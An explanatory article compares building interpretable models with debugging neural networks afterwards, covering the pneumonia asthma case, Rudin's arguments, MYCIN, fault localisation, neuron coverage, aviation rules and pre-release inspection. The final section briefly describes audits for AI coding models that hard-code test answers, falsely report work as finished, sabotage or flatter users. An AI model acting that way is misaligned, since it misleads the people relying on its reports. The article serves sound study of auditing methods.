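# Designing neural networks for inspection before release, compared with debugging them afterwards

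## What it means to inspect or debug a trained network

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. A programmer writes the general structure, and a training procedure then adjusts a large set of numbers inside it until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, so its builders can't look them up in the source code and need other ways to find faults. They can examine the finished network before release, or wait for it to fail and trace the failure back to its cause. In an often-retold example from the mid-1990s, researchers on a medical project refused to use their most accurate network.

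### The pneumonia models

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The researchers trained several kinds of model, and the neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older statistical method that adds up weighted inputs. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.) A less accurate method, which learned if-then rules, produced the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

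Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die was true of the records. These patients had usually gone straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well enough to lower their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that they probably also watched their breathing more closely and sought help sooner. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have sent home patients with asthma, whose low death rate depended on intensive care.

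Caruana and colleagues list ways the team could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, dropping the asthma input, or changing the recorded outcomes. But the team chose logistic regression instead, because nobody could tell what else in the network needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single number that the team could set to zero or make positive. The team had inferred that the network learned the asthma pattern, without finding it by inspection. They reasoned that a more accurate model of the same data must have learned whatever the rule learner had.

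Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs for each, and trained a generalised additive model on it. The prediction of such a model is a sum of one curve per input:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

The additive model has the general form g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ), where E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve that is learned in training and that a person can plot, and g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the terms add. Here g is the log-odds, which for a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A patient at the average risk of about 10% has a total of −2.2. If one curve adds 1, the total becomes −1.2 and the risk rises to about 23%. The pneumonia model also had terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for pairs of inputs, shown as heat maps. It used 10 of the 1,035 possible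 pairs, so 56 plots make up the entire model. Its AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The comparison did not include a neural network, though Caruana later judged the additive model to be as accurate as the best of the old neural networks.

The asthma term was again below zero, but this time a chart showed this before anyone used the model. Caruana and colleagues say the term can be deleted or redrawn by hand so that asthma adds risk. Deleting it does not shift the predictions up or down overall, because every curve averages zero across the training patients. Other charts showed two effects that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, possibly for the same reason as asthma. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, meaning that staff had not measured it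 or had assumed it was normal, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

Such charts describe only correlations, and Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing inputs and retraining would change some of the curves for the other inputs. A reader still needs to know some medicine to see that the asthma curve is wrong.

### Inspection, testing and debugging

Inspection means examining a trained network before release, alongside testing, to find out what it has learned and how it may fail. Debugging starts when someone observes a failure, and involves finding the cause, changing the system and checking the change. It can begin at any stage where a failure appears, but the serious cases begin once the model is in use.

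Testing alone would not have caught the asthma fault. In an ordinary test, researchers run the model on cases held back from training and count its errors. The held-back patients had received the same care as the training patients, including early admission to intensive care, so a model that relied on this pattern scored well. Caruana also points out that the pattern is not an error for an insurer who wants to forecast deaths under the usual treatment, but becomes one when a hospital uses the forecast to decide who gets that treatment. An inspector therefore has to know what the model will be used for as well as what it has learned.

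If the hospital had released the network, debugging would have begun after asthma patients died at home. It would probably have taken several deaths, since some low-risk patients die under any model, and someone would have had to notice that these patients all had asthma. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a real fault that surfaced in use. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed predictions from a company called BreezoMeter that rated the air quality as good while people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could see the failure but could not trace its cause because the model was proprietary.

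A fault can arise long before anyone finds it. The asthma fault was in the data before training began. Caruana advises against deleting the asthma column, and would instead keep such variables and use a model that people can read and edit. One likely reason is that other inputs carry part of the same information (wheezing is also among the 46), so a model without the column could still learn some of the pattern from inputs that nobody would think to check.

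### The parts of a network and some tools for reading them

In the additive model the asthma fault sits in one curve, but a neural network has no such single place. A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each of its inputs by a *weight*, a number set during training, and adds up the results. If a neuron in a pneumonia network has a weight of 0.5 for age in decades and −0.8 for asthma, then for a 70-year-old with asthma it computes 0.5 × 7 − 0.8 × 1 = 2.7. This result is an *activation*, a number that the network computes afresh for each patient using the same weights. Further neurons combine it with the activations of other neurons and pass on the results, so the influence of asthma spreads over many weights that also serve other purposes.

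*Logits* are the scores a network gives its possible outputs before it converts those scores into probabilities. The average pneumonia patient's score of −2.2 is a logit. A language model, which predicts the next word of a text, computes a logit for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. If "Paris" gets 12 and "Lyon" gets 8 after the words "The capital of France is", the model gives Paris a probability e⁴ (about 55) times that of Lyon.

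A single neuron often stands for more than one thing. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts if each concept has its own pattern of activations, say (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) for boats and (−0.5, −0.87) for music. These patterns are directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Someone who looks only at the first neuron and reads −0.5 cannot tell boats from music. The arrangement works as long as the concepts seldom occur together. When boats and music occur together, their patterns add up to (−1, 0), and each concept registers at only half its strength.

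A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. They might record the network's activations for a thousand patients with asthma and a thousand without, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new patients, the information is present in the network. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), notes that this does not show whether the network uses the information.

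A researcher using a probe has to decide beforehand what to look for, but one using a *sparse autoencoder* does not. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned list, then rebuilds the original activations from those features. Given (−0.5, 0.87) in the example above, a good one would give boats a strength of 1 and dogs and music a strength of 0. For a layer with a thousand neurons, the list might have tens of thousands of features, with a few dozen active at a time. People then have to work out what each feature stands for. The rebuilt activations also differ somewhat from the real ones, so the features describe an approximation of the network.

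### Post-hoc and built-in interpretability

All these tools are forms of post-hoc interpretability, which people use to explain a network after training. In built-in interpretability, designers constrain a model's structure or training so that the parts used in the explanation also produce the output. Gao and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the interpretable parts lie on the path of computation, so that changing them changes the output.

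Two charts can show the same relationship even though a model uses only one of them to make predictions. The additive model uses its asthma plot to calculate risk, so redrawing the plot would change the prediction for the next patient with asthma. Partial dependence is a standard technique that Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, uses as an example of explaining a black box, a model whose workings nobody can follow. An analyst sets asthma to "yes" for every patient in the data, leaves the rest of each record alone and averages the model's predictions, then does the same with "no". The value at v is (1/N) Σ f̂(v, xᵢ), where N is the number of patients, f̂ is the model and xᵢ is everything else in patient i's record. The method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works for any model. An analyst could have drawn such a chart for the 1990s network,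 and it might well have looked like the additive model's asthma plot. But the network would not use the chart to make predictions, so redrawing it would not change them.

The line between built-in and post-hoc explanation is less clear for some methods. Researchers can switch off a neuron in an ordinary network and watch the output change. The neuron is part of the computation, but the researchers supply its label, so Gao and colleagues count such experiments as post-hoc. Other networks pass predictions through a layer of human-named concepts but let extra information bypass it to maintain accuracy. The survey classes these as built-in, although their explanations match the computation less fully.

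A built-in explanation can also grow too large for anyone to read. Caruana and colleagues trained a second additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it had more than 4,000 terms. Rather than present them all, they showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. Every term was still part of the model's computation, but inspecting them all would have taken a long time.

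### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, instead of trying to explain black boxes. Rudin says an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the two models always agreed, the simpler one could replace the black box. The explanation must therefore disagree with the black box in some cases, and if it is wrong in one case out of ten, a user does not know which one.

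A simple model that closely imitates another model's predictions may not explain them, because it can reach the same predictions from different inputs. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so the simple model could depend on race even if COMPAS never used it.

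The other part of the argument is that people need not give up accuracy to get a model they can read. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced three rules from data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise they predict no arrest. The rules and COMPAS have similar error rates on the Broward data, which is evidence that secrecy and the additional information did not make COMPAS more accurate. However, the comparison does not test the rules against a neural network. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin herself thinks it would be readable if its owner published it.

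In her own work on electrical failures in New York City, different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the results to find and correct mistakes in the data.

Rudin explains why an accurate simple model might exist using the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models whose accuracy comes within a chosen margin of the best. Because a dataset is finite, it often cannot determine which of many different models is right, so the set may be very large. A large and varied set probably contains some models that a simpler function can approximate well, and then the simpler function is in the set too. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives mathematical bounds that support this argument. It also gives a practical sign to look for: when many standard methods perform about equally well on a dataset, the set tends to be large, and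 simple accurate models tend to exist.

Finding one is harder. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, a rule is kept only if it removes at least one error per hundred cases. Problems of this type are computationally hard in general, although CORELS solved the Broward case in under a minute. Rudin suggests that the law might forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well, or at least require sellers to report how well interpretable models perform.

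### How far the argument reaches

The Rashomon argument depends on the set of good models being large, and Rudin only suspects that it often is. The evidence is best for tables in which every column means something by itself, such as age or number of prior arrests. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write that most methods perform about equally well on such tables, and that neural networks generally have no advantage. They add that neural networks do have one on raw data such as images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word is of little use alone.

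Newer results on tabular data mostly support her view. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an additive model with pair terms on 300 datasets, and it ranked in the top third of about 30 methods. They then removed regions of the training data from 40 datasets and tested on the missing regions. The additive model lost less accuracy there than LightGBM, a strong method that combines many decision trees and the only rival in this part of the study. But their model starts with a term for every pair of inputs, so it is much harder to read than 56 plots. In *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 51 hand-picked datasets, the best results came from combinations of different kinds of model, which nobody can read as one set of curves. That benchmark scores a model by how often it beats the others, so a model that always loses narrowly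 ranks low, even though a margin that small might not matter to a hospital.

In text and images, many inputs matter jointly, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance in such cases. Suppose a model judges whether a phrase is favourable by adding one score for the adjective and one for the presence or absence of "not". It should rate "good" and "not bad" above zero, and "bad" and "not good" below. But the total for "good" and "not bad" contains the same four scores as the total for "bad" and "not good", so the totals are equal and cannot be positive for one pair and negative for the other. Adding a term for the combination of adjective and "not" solves this case, but longer sentences need terms for many words at once. In images, even pairwise terms become unmanageable, since 46 inputs make 1,035 pairs but a small picture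 of 224 by 224 pixels makes about 1.26 billion.

Rudin argues that networks can be designed for inspection even when they classify images. She points to networks that end in a *prototype layer*, which compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird by how closely its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The network uses these comparisons to classify the picture, and Rudin reports accuracy close to that of the original networks. Still, an ordinary network computes the features that the layer compares, so a reader can see which patches count as similar but not why.

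The case for post-hoc tools starts from the fact that nobody designed the most capable models to be interpretable. According to Gao and colleagues, models that were transparent by construction have typically lacked the power for complex language tasks, though recent designs are closing the gap. Rudin's proposed ban would not cover large language models, because no interpretable model does the same work equally well. Developers release these models anyway, and someone has to examine them with the tools available. Critics reply that a bad explanation can be worse than none, since it leads people to trust a model more than they should. The viewpoint article *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations* cites findings that post-hoc methods systematically disagree about the same predictions, and calls for neural networks that are interpretable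 by design instead of a return to traditional models. Such designs would not help with the networks already in use. The pneumonia researchers could fall back on logistic regression, which lowered AUC by about 0.02 on the dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reused. The maker of a language model has no such substitute, and must inspect the model with imperfect tools, release it unexamined or hold it back.

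## Why the debugging of rule-based programs carries over only in part

To debug an ordinary program, programmers state what it should have done, reproduce the failure, locate the fault, change it and rerun the tests. Each step relies on some property of the program. For example, programmers can locate a fault only if it is in a specific part of the program, and a repair is safe only if it leaves most other behaviour unchanged. Rule-based programs meet these conditions fairly well, but trained networks often don't.

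### A wrong diagnosis in MYCIN

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford wrote MYCIN, an expert system, which is a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. Given the details of a patient with an infection, MYCIN listed the likely bacterial causes and recommended antibiotics. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a companion program that let a doctor who knew no programming find and repair faults in MYCIN's rules.

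In Davis's example, MYCIN's list for a patient with a blood infection contained *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert checking the case said that *Pseudomonas* should not have been there and that two other bacteria were missing. TEIRESIAS had recorded the rules that MYCIN used, and it displayed the one behind the *Pseudomonas* conclusion, Rule 184. If the category of the organism is unknown and the organism has certain features under the microscope and in culture, this rule adds weak evidence (strength 0.3) for *Pseudomonas*.

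The expert accepted the rule but objected that the category should have been known, because the organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displayed the two rules that could have reached this conclusion and marked the condition that had stopped each one. The expert judged both rules correct, so a rule had to be missing. He typed in Rule 383: if the infection is a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile site and the organism entered through the gut, there is strong evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS reran the case with the answers saved from the original session, and all three errors were gone. Rule 184 no longer applied, and another rule used the newly known category to add the two missing bacteria.

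Davis had planted the fault by deleting one of MYCIN's rules, so the example shows how the method works but not how often it succeeds. The method also depends on Davis's stated assumption that the expert can understand how the program combines its rules. Each of MYCIN's rules was a statement about medicine, and a doctor could follow how the program chained them together.

### Ranking lines of code by suspicion

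Most software has no such record of its reasoning, but programmers usually have a set of tests and can see which lines of code each test runs. Tarantula is a technique that ranks the lines using only this information and the test results. Jones and Harrold (2005), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, give its score for a line s as

suspiciousness(s) = (failed(s) / total failed) ÷ (passed(s) / total passed + failed(s) / total failed)

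where failed(s) and passed(s) are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line. A line that only failing tests run scores 1, and a line that only passing tests run scores 0.

The example is a 13-line program that should return the middle one of three numbers, x, y and z. Line 7 sets the answer to y when it should set it to x. Of six tests, only the one with 2, 1 and 3 fails, because it runs line 7 and returns 1 instead of 2. A passing test with 3, 3 and 5 also runs line 7, but x and y are equal there, so the mistake makes no difference. The score of line 7 is therefore (1/1) ÷ (1/5 + 1/1) = 0.83. Line 6, which two passing tests run, scores 0.71, and a line that every test runs scores 0.5. A programmer who works down the ranking looks at the faulty line first. A stricter method, which rules out every line that any passing test has run, would have ruled out line 7 too and left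 nothing to examine.

### One loan error, repaired twice

Suppose a bank decides on loans with a program of four rules and uses the first rule that applies:

1. Refuse if debt is above 35,000.
2. Approve if income is at least 60,000.
3. Approve if income is at least 40,000 and debt is below 10,000.
4. Refuse everyone else.

Applicant A earns 30,000 and has no debt. The bank's written policy is to approve people who earn at least 30,000 and have little debt, but the program refuses A. Rules 1 to 3 do not apply, so rule 4 decides, and a programmer who compares rule 3 with the policy finds that someone typed 40,000 instead of 30,000. Correcting the number gets A approved. It also changes the decision for everyone else who earns at least 30,000 but less than 40,000 and owes less than 10,000. The programmer can see this from the rule itself, and the policy was meant to include these people.

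Now suppose the bank uses a network with two hidden neurons, meaning neurons between the inputs and the output. Income and debt are in tens of thousands, and each hidden neuron outputs zero when its sum is negative:

neuron 1 = max(0, income − debt)

neuron 2 = max(0, debt − 3)

score = neuron 1 − 2 × neuron 2 − 3.5

The bank approves anyone with a score above zero. For A, neurons 1 and 2 have activations of 3 and 0, so the score is 3 − 0 − 3.5 = −0.5, and the network makes the same error as the program. Nothing in the network corresponds to the mistaken 40,000, so an engineer has to choose which weight to change. Raising neuron 1's weight in the score from 1 to 1.2 gives A a score of 3.6 − 3.5 = 0.1, so the bank approves A. But applicant C, who earns 50,000 and owes 20,000, also produces activations of 3 and 0, so C's score rises to 0.1 too and the bank now wrongly approves C.

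| Applicant | Income | Debt | Correct decision | Original score | Score after raising the weight of neuron 1 | Score after also changing the debt weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 | 0 | approve | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 60,000 | 20,000 | approve | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 50,000 | 20,000 | refuse | −0.5 | 0.1 | −1.1 |
| D | 80,000 | 40,000 | refuse | −1.5 | −0.7 | −3.1 |
| E | 70,000 | 30,000 | approve | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.5 |

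Changing the score formula alone cannot make the network approve A and refuse C, because the formula receives the same two numbers for both. The engineer also has to change a hidden neuron, for example by making neuron 1 subtract 1.5 times the debt instead of the debt itself. If the bank tests only applicants A to D, all the tests then pass. But applicant E, whom the original network correctly approved, now scores 1.2 × (7 − 4.5) − 3.5 = −0.5 and is refused.

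With two inputs and two neurons, the engineer could still work out by hand who is affected. The change from 1 to 1.2, for instance, newly approves people with debts of up to 30,000 whose income exceeds their debt by between about 29,200 and 35,000. A larger network could fit the bank's policy more closely, but nobody could do this calculation by hand for millions of weights.

### Stating the expected behaviour

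The bank had a written policy, so everyone could agree that refusing A was an error. People often train networks for tasks where nobody can write a policy like that, such as recognising a bird in a photograph. The specification then consists of the training examples and a required accuracy on held-back cases, which leaves much of the network's intended behaviour unspecified.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-back data. Their example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease, and the number of days D they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case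 counts determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.3 per day both for β = 0.5 and D = 5 and for β = 0.4 and D = 10, so the two versions fit the early data equally well. But the model's equations give a peak of about 23% of the population infected at once if D is 5, and about 40% if D is 10. The fitting procedure returns one version or the other depending on where it starts its search.

Neural networks can also score almost the same on a standard test but differ on other inputs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, changing only the random seed, which determines choices such as the initial weights. On the standard test, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so some copies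 probably got about 15% right and others about 24%. The standard scores did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated pictures. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, two copies disagreed about 51% of the time on average, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Copies of a larger, more accurate model disagreed less, but still more often on the unusual photographs (25%) than on the ordinary ones (9%).

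The problem also appeared in medical models. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease from pictures of the retina. Accuracy varied more between the copies on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. They made a similar comparison across skin types for a network that classifies skin conditions, but the results were weaker, and they call them exploratory.

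The asthma fault in the pneumonia models arose differently. Any model that fitted the hospital's records well would tend to learn it, whatever its random seed. A fault caused by underspecification may appear in one copy and not in the next, even though nobody changed the data or the code. Rudin's hope of finding a simple, accurate model also depends on there being many accurate models. Because these models can behave differently, someone debugging a network needs a separate test for each required behaviour unless the standard accuracy test already guarantees it.

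### Reproducing and locating the failure

Reproducing a failure carries over well. TEIRESIAS could rerun a consultation because MYCIN had saved the expert's answers. Engineers can likewise save a network's weights, its input and any random numbers used to choose among outputs, then replay the failure and record every activation. For an exact replay, they may also need to fix the order in which the hardware adds numbers, because computers round after each addition and a different order can slightly change the total.

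The recording doesn't show where the fault is, however. Tarantula works because different tests run different lines, and it does fairly well on the loan program. If a rule counts as run whenever the program checks it, only A and C reach rules 3 and 4, which each score 1 ÷ (1/4 + 1) = 0.8. Rule 2 scores 0.57 and rule 1 scores 0.5. But a standard network computes every neuron for every input, so every neuron takes part in every test, failing or passing, and scores 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5.

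Counting a neuron only when its activation is above zero helps little in the loan network. Neuron 1 is active for all five applicants and still scores 0.5. Neuron 2 is active only for D, whom the network correctly refuses, so it scores 0. Neuron 1 therefore ranks first, but every decision depends on it anyway.

Engineers can still look for when a failure arose. During training they usually save copies of the weights at intervals, called *checkpoints*, and they can run the failing input on each one. If the failure persists once it has appeared, they can start with the middle checkpoint and keep halving the range, which takes about ten runs for a thousand checkpoints. Programmers search old versions of source code in the same way, but the change they find is a few edited lines, whereas neighbouring checkpoints may differ in nearly every weight. The engineers also learn which training examples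 came just before the failure. This is a useful lead, but earlier training may have made the network prone to the failure.

### Changing one thing without changing others

In the loan network, both repairs altered decisions that had been right. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) describes this as a general property of systems that learn from data: "changing anything changes everything". If engineers add or remove an input and retrain, for example, the weights on the remaining inputs can all shift. Many models can fit the same data, and retraining can produce a different one, so some behaviour may change for reasons unrelated to the repair. Model-editing methods try to confine a change to a single fact or behaviour.

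Large collections of rules had a milder form of the same problem. One new rule removed three errors from MYCIN's diagnosis because other rules depended on its conclusion, and a bad rule could have spread errors in the same way. Davis found that people could rarely predict how a new rule would affect a consultation, so rerunning the whole consultation was easier. The experts on the project sometimes came across old rules that seemed to make very little sense. TEIRESIAS therefore required anyone who made a change to type in a reason, which it stored with the person's name, the date and the patient's case. Even a puzzling rule is a short statement that a doctor can read, question and delete. Nobody can write down a comparable reason for one weight among the millions in a neural network, because training set it jointly with all the others.

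### Tests that carry over

Regression tests, which rerun old cases after every change to check that nothing has broken, work for networks too. The set of cases has to be large, because in the loan example four applicants were not enough to reveal the harm to E. It also helps to compare two versions case by case instead of by average accuracy. The ResNet-50 copies had almost the same accuracy on the standard test, yet any two disagreed on about 16% of its pictures.

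Engineers can also test whether an output changes as it should when an input changes, even if they don't know the correct output. For example, a loan network should never switch from approval to refusal when only the applicant's income rises. The original loan network passes this test but still refuses A, so such tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

D'Amour and colleagues used this type of test on 100 versions of BERT, a language model, that they had trained to rate how similar two sentences are. They had each version compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and repeated this for other professions. A model without gender associations should give both pairs the same rating on average. They then measured the correlation between the difference in ratings and the actual share of women in each profession. It ranged from 0.3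 to 0.7 across the versions, although the versions agreed with human ratings about equally well on the ordinary test (0.87 to 0.90). A developer who found a weak association in one version therefore could not assume that a retrained version would also have a weak one.

### Neuron coverage

Passing tests say little about code that no test has run, so programmers measure *code coverage*, the share of a program's code that their tests run. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found this nearly useless for networks. In most of the systems they examined, a single random input ran 100% of the code, because the code consists of the same multiplications and additions for every input. They proposed to measure neurons instead:

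neuron coverage = (neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold) / (all neurons)

The same single input usually covered less than 10% of the neurons. Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that tells faces from cars but mistakes a clown's face with a red nose for a car. Random tests will probably miss this error, because few pictures show clowns and so few activate the neurons for "nose" and "red" together.

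DeepXplore, a tool by Pei and colleagues, takes several networks trained for the same task and a picture on which they agree. It calculates how each small change to the picture would affect the networks, then alters the picture step by step until one network disagrees with the others and more neurons are active. The disagreement signals a likely error, so nobody needs to label the picture, but the method can't find an error that all the networks share. The tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks. In one case, a network for self-driving cars correctly steered left, but steered right, into a guardrail, when the same picture was slightly darker.

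These errors are not evidence that coverage was a good guide, because DeepXplore was also searching for disagreement. In the loan network, coverage is misleading. With a threshold of zero, applicant D alone activates both hidden neurons, giving 100% coverage, but the network handles D correctly. Applicant A, who exposes the fault, activates only one of them.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested on eight networks whether neuron coverage measures the quality of tests. They modified two standard attacks, which alter a picture slightly so that a network gets it wrong, to increase neuron coverage by varying amounts. This gave them 2,095 sets of tests with over 200,000 pictures. They then checked whether the sets with higher coverage exposed more errors. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation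 between coverage and errors found, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the pictures less natural, with negative correlations in 44 of 64 results.

Harel-Canada and colleagues used a narrow definition of error, counting only successful attacks, and they do not claim that neuron coverage is useless. They also note that researchers have raised similar doubts about code coverage in ordinary software. Still, their results are strong evidence against generating tests simply to raise neuron coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) supports this conclusion, reporting that tests guided by coverage found fewer defects than tests guided by gradients, which indicate how to change an input to cause an error. Retraining a network on the failures found by one method also did not repair those found by the other.

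Other researchers have tried finer measures. *TensorFuzz* (2018) describes one that divides the range of values each neuron took during training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) adds measures for whole layers. A finer count makes it harder for one input to reach full coverage, but it still doesn't measure whether the outputs are right.

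### Software for aircraft

Aviation has some of the strictest rules for checking software, and they depend heavily on the link between requirements and code. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on board aircraft, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They also trace code back to requirements to find any that serves no purpose. They then measure how much of the program's structure the tests exercise, and must be more thorough when a failure would be more dangerous.

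For the most critical software, the standard requires *modified condition/decision coverage*. Tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Rule 3 of the loan program has two conditions, income of at least 40,000 and debt below 10,000, so it needs three tests. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and no debt meets both conditions, applicant A fails only on income, and applicant C fails only on debt. Testing A exposes the typing error if the tester takes the expected answer from the bank's policy rather than the code.

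In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) provide a tool that computes a version of this measure for neurons, along with several forms of neuron coverage. They tried the measures on image classifiers and on TaxiNet, a network for steering aircraft on the ground. Such a tool can report which neurons the tests have exercised, but it cannot supply the other half of the aviation method, because no neuron implements a particular requirement.

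The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, puts more weight on the training data and on tests of the whole component. It wants evidence that a learned component works safely within a declared range of conditions, including defined requirements, robustness tests, monitoring and a record of which version is in use. Developers must also control how they collect, select and label the training data, and make sure the data represent the conditions of use. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA intends to keep learned components out of the most critical functions at first, and to forbid safety-related ones from continuing to learn in service. The network on the aircraft would then stay the same as the one the developers tested.

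EASA published its first proposed rules (NPA 2025-07) in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work with them, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes them as guidance in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had yet to publish its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 it also released a draft concept paper that extends its technical guidance to advanced automation, including operations where the human user is remote or absent.

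## Inspecting a finished network before release

Aviation regulators can restrict a learned component to a declared range of conditions, but users may ask a language model for almost anything, and its makers did not design its internal workings for people to read. Inspectors therefore choose the risks that matter most, test the model's behaviour, search for inputs that make it fail, read its activations and search its training data. They then judge whether the evidence supports release.

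### The steps of an inspection

Suppose a company wants to release a model that writes software. The inspectors start by listing the failures that would matter, such as deleting a user's files or reporting unfinished work as finished. For example, a programmer might ask for a function and supply three test cases, and the model might write code that passes the tests by looking up the three expected answers but doesn't work for any other input.

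The risks that inspectors choose to test for affect what they find. Petri, an automated tool from Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), expands short instructions into long conversations with a model and scores the results. Its standard instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's results to an automated investigator looking for other kinds of fault. One was a tendency to withhold information from users who might harm animals. The investigator identified it in 60 of 64 attempts with ordinary chat alone, but in only 37 when it also had Petri's results. With those results, it asked the model fewer questions, and many of them followed up ideas from Petri. Petri's results did help with a different fault, agreeing with users who are wrong, raising the number of identifications from 17 to 41.

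After choosing the risks, the inspectors give the model a fixed set of tasks and count its failures. To test for false claims of success, they could use 500 programming tasks that have no solution, where the right response is to say so. Fixed tests make it easy to compare two versions of a model. In a search for failures, a person or another model instead reads each answer before choosing the next prompt, and asks more about any odd ones.

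Probes and sparse autoencoders can then suggest what information the network holds. To find out whether the network uses it, inspectors change the activations and watch the output. In an *ablation*, they replace part of the network's activity with zero or an average. In *steering*, they add something to it. They might record one layer's activations for pairs of honest and dishonest answers, and calculate the average difference, v. In later conversations they replace each activation h in that layer with

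h + αv

where α sets the strength. If the model then reveals something that it had left out before, the inspectors have a lead to check.

Inspectors with access to the training data can also search it for examples that might have caused a suspected behaviour. Outsiders rarely have this access.

The final judgement has to take account of false alarms as well as missed faults, because an inspector who suspects every model will never miss a bad one but doesn't help the company decide which models to release.

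### Ten thousand clean tests

Suppose a model fails with the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. For 10,000 clean trials the bound is 0.0003, or 300 failures in a million similar uses. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but a model with a rate of 0.0003 would pass all 10,000 trials one time in twenty. The inspectors would need about three million clean trials to lower the bound to one failure in a million. A single failure in the 10,000 trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or roughly 470 in a million.

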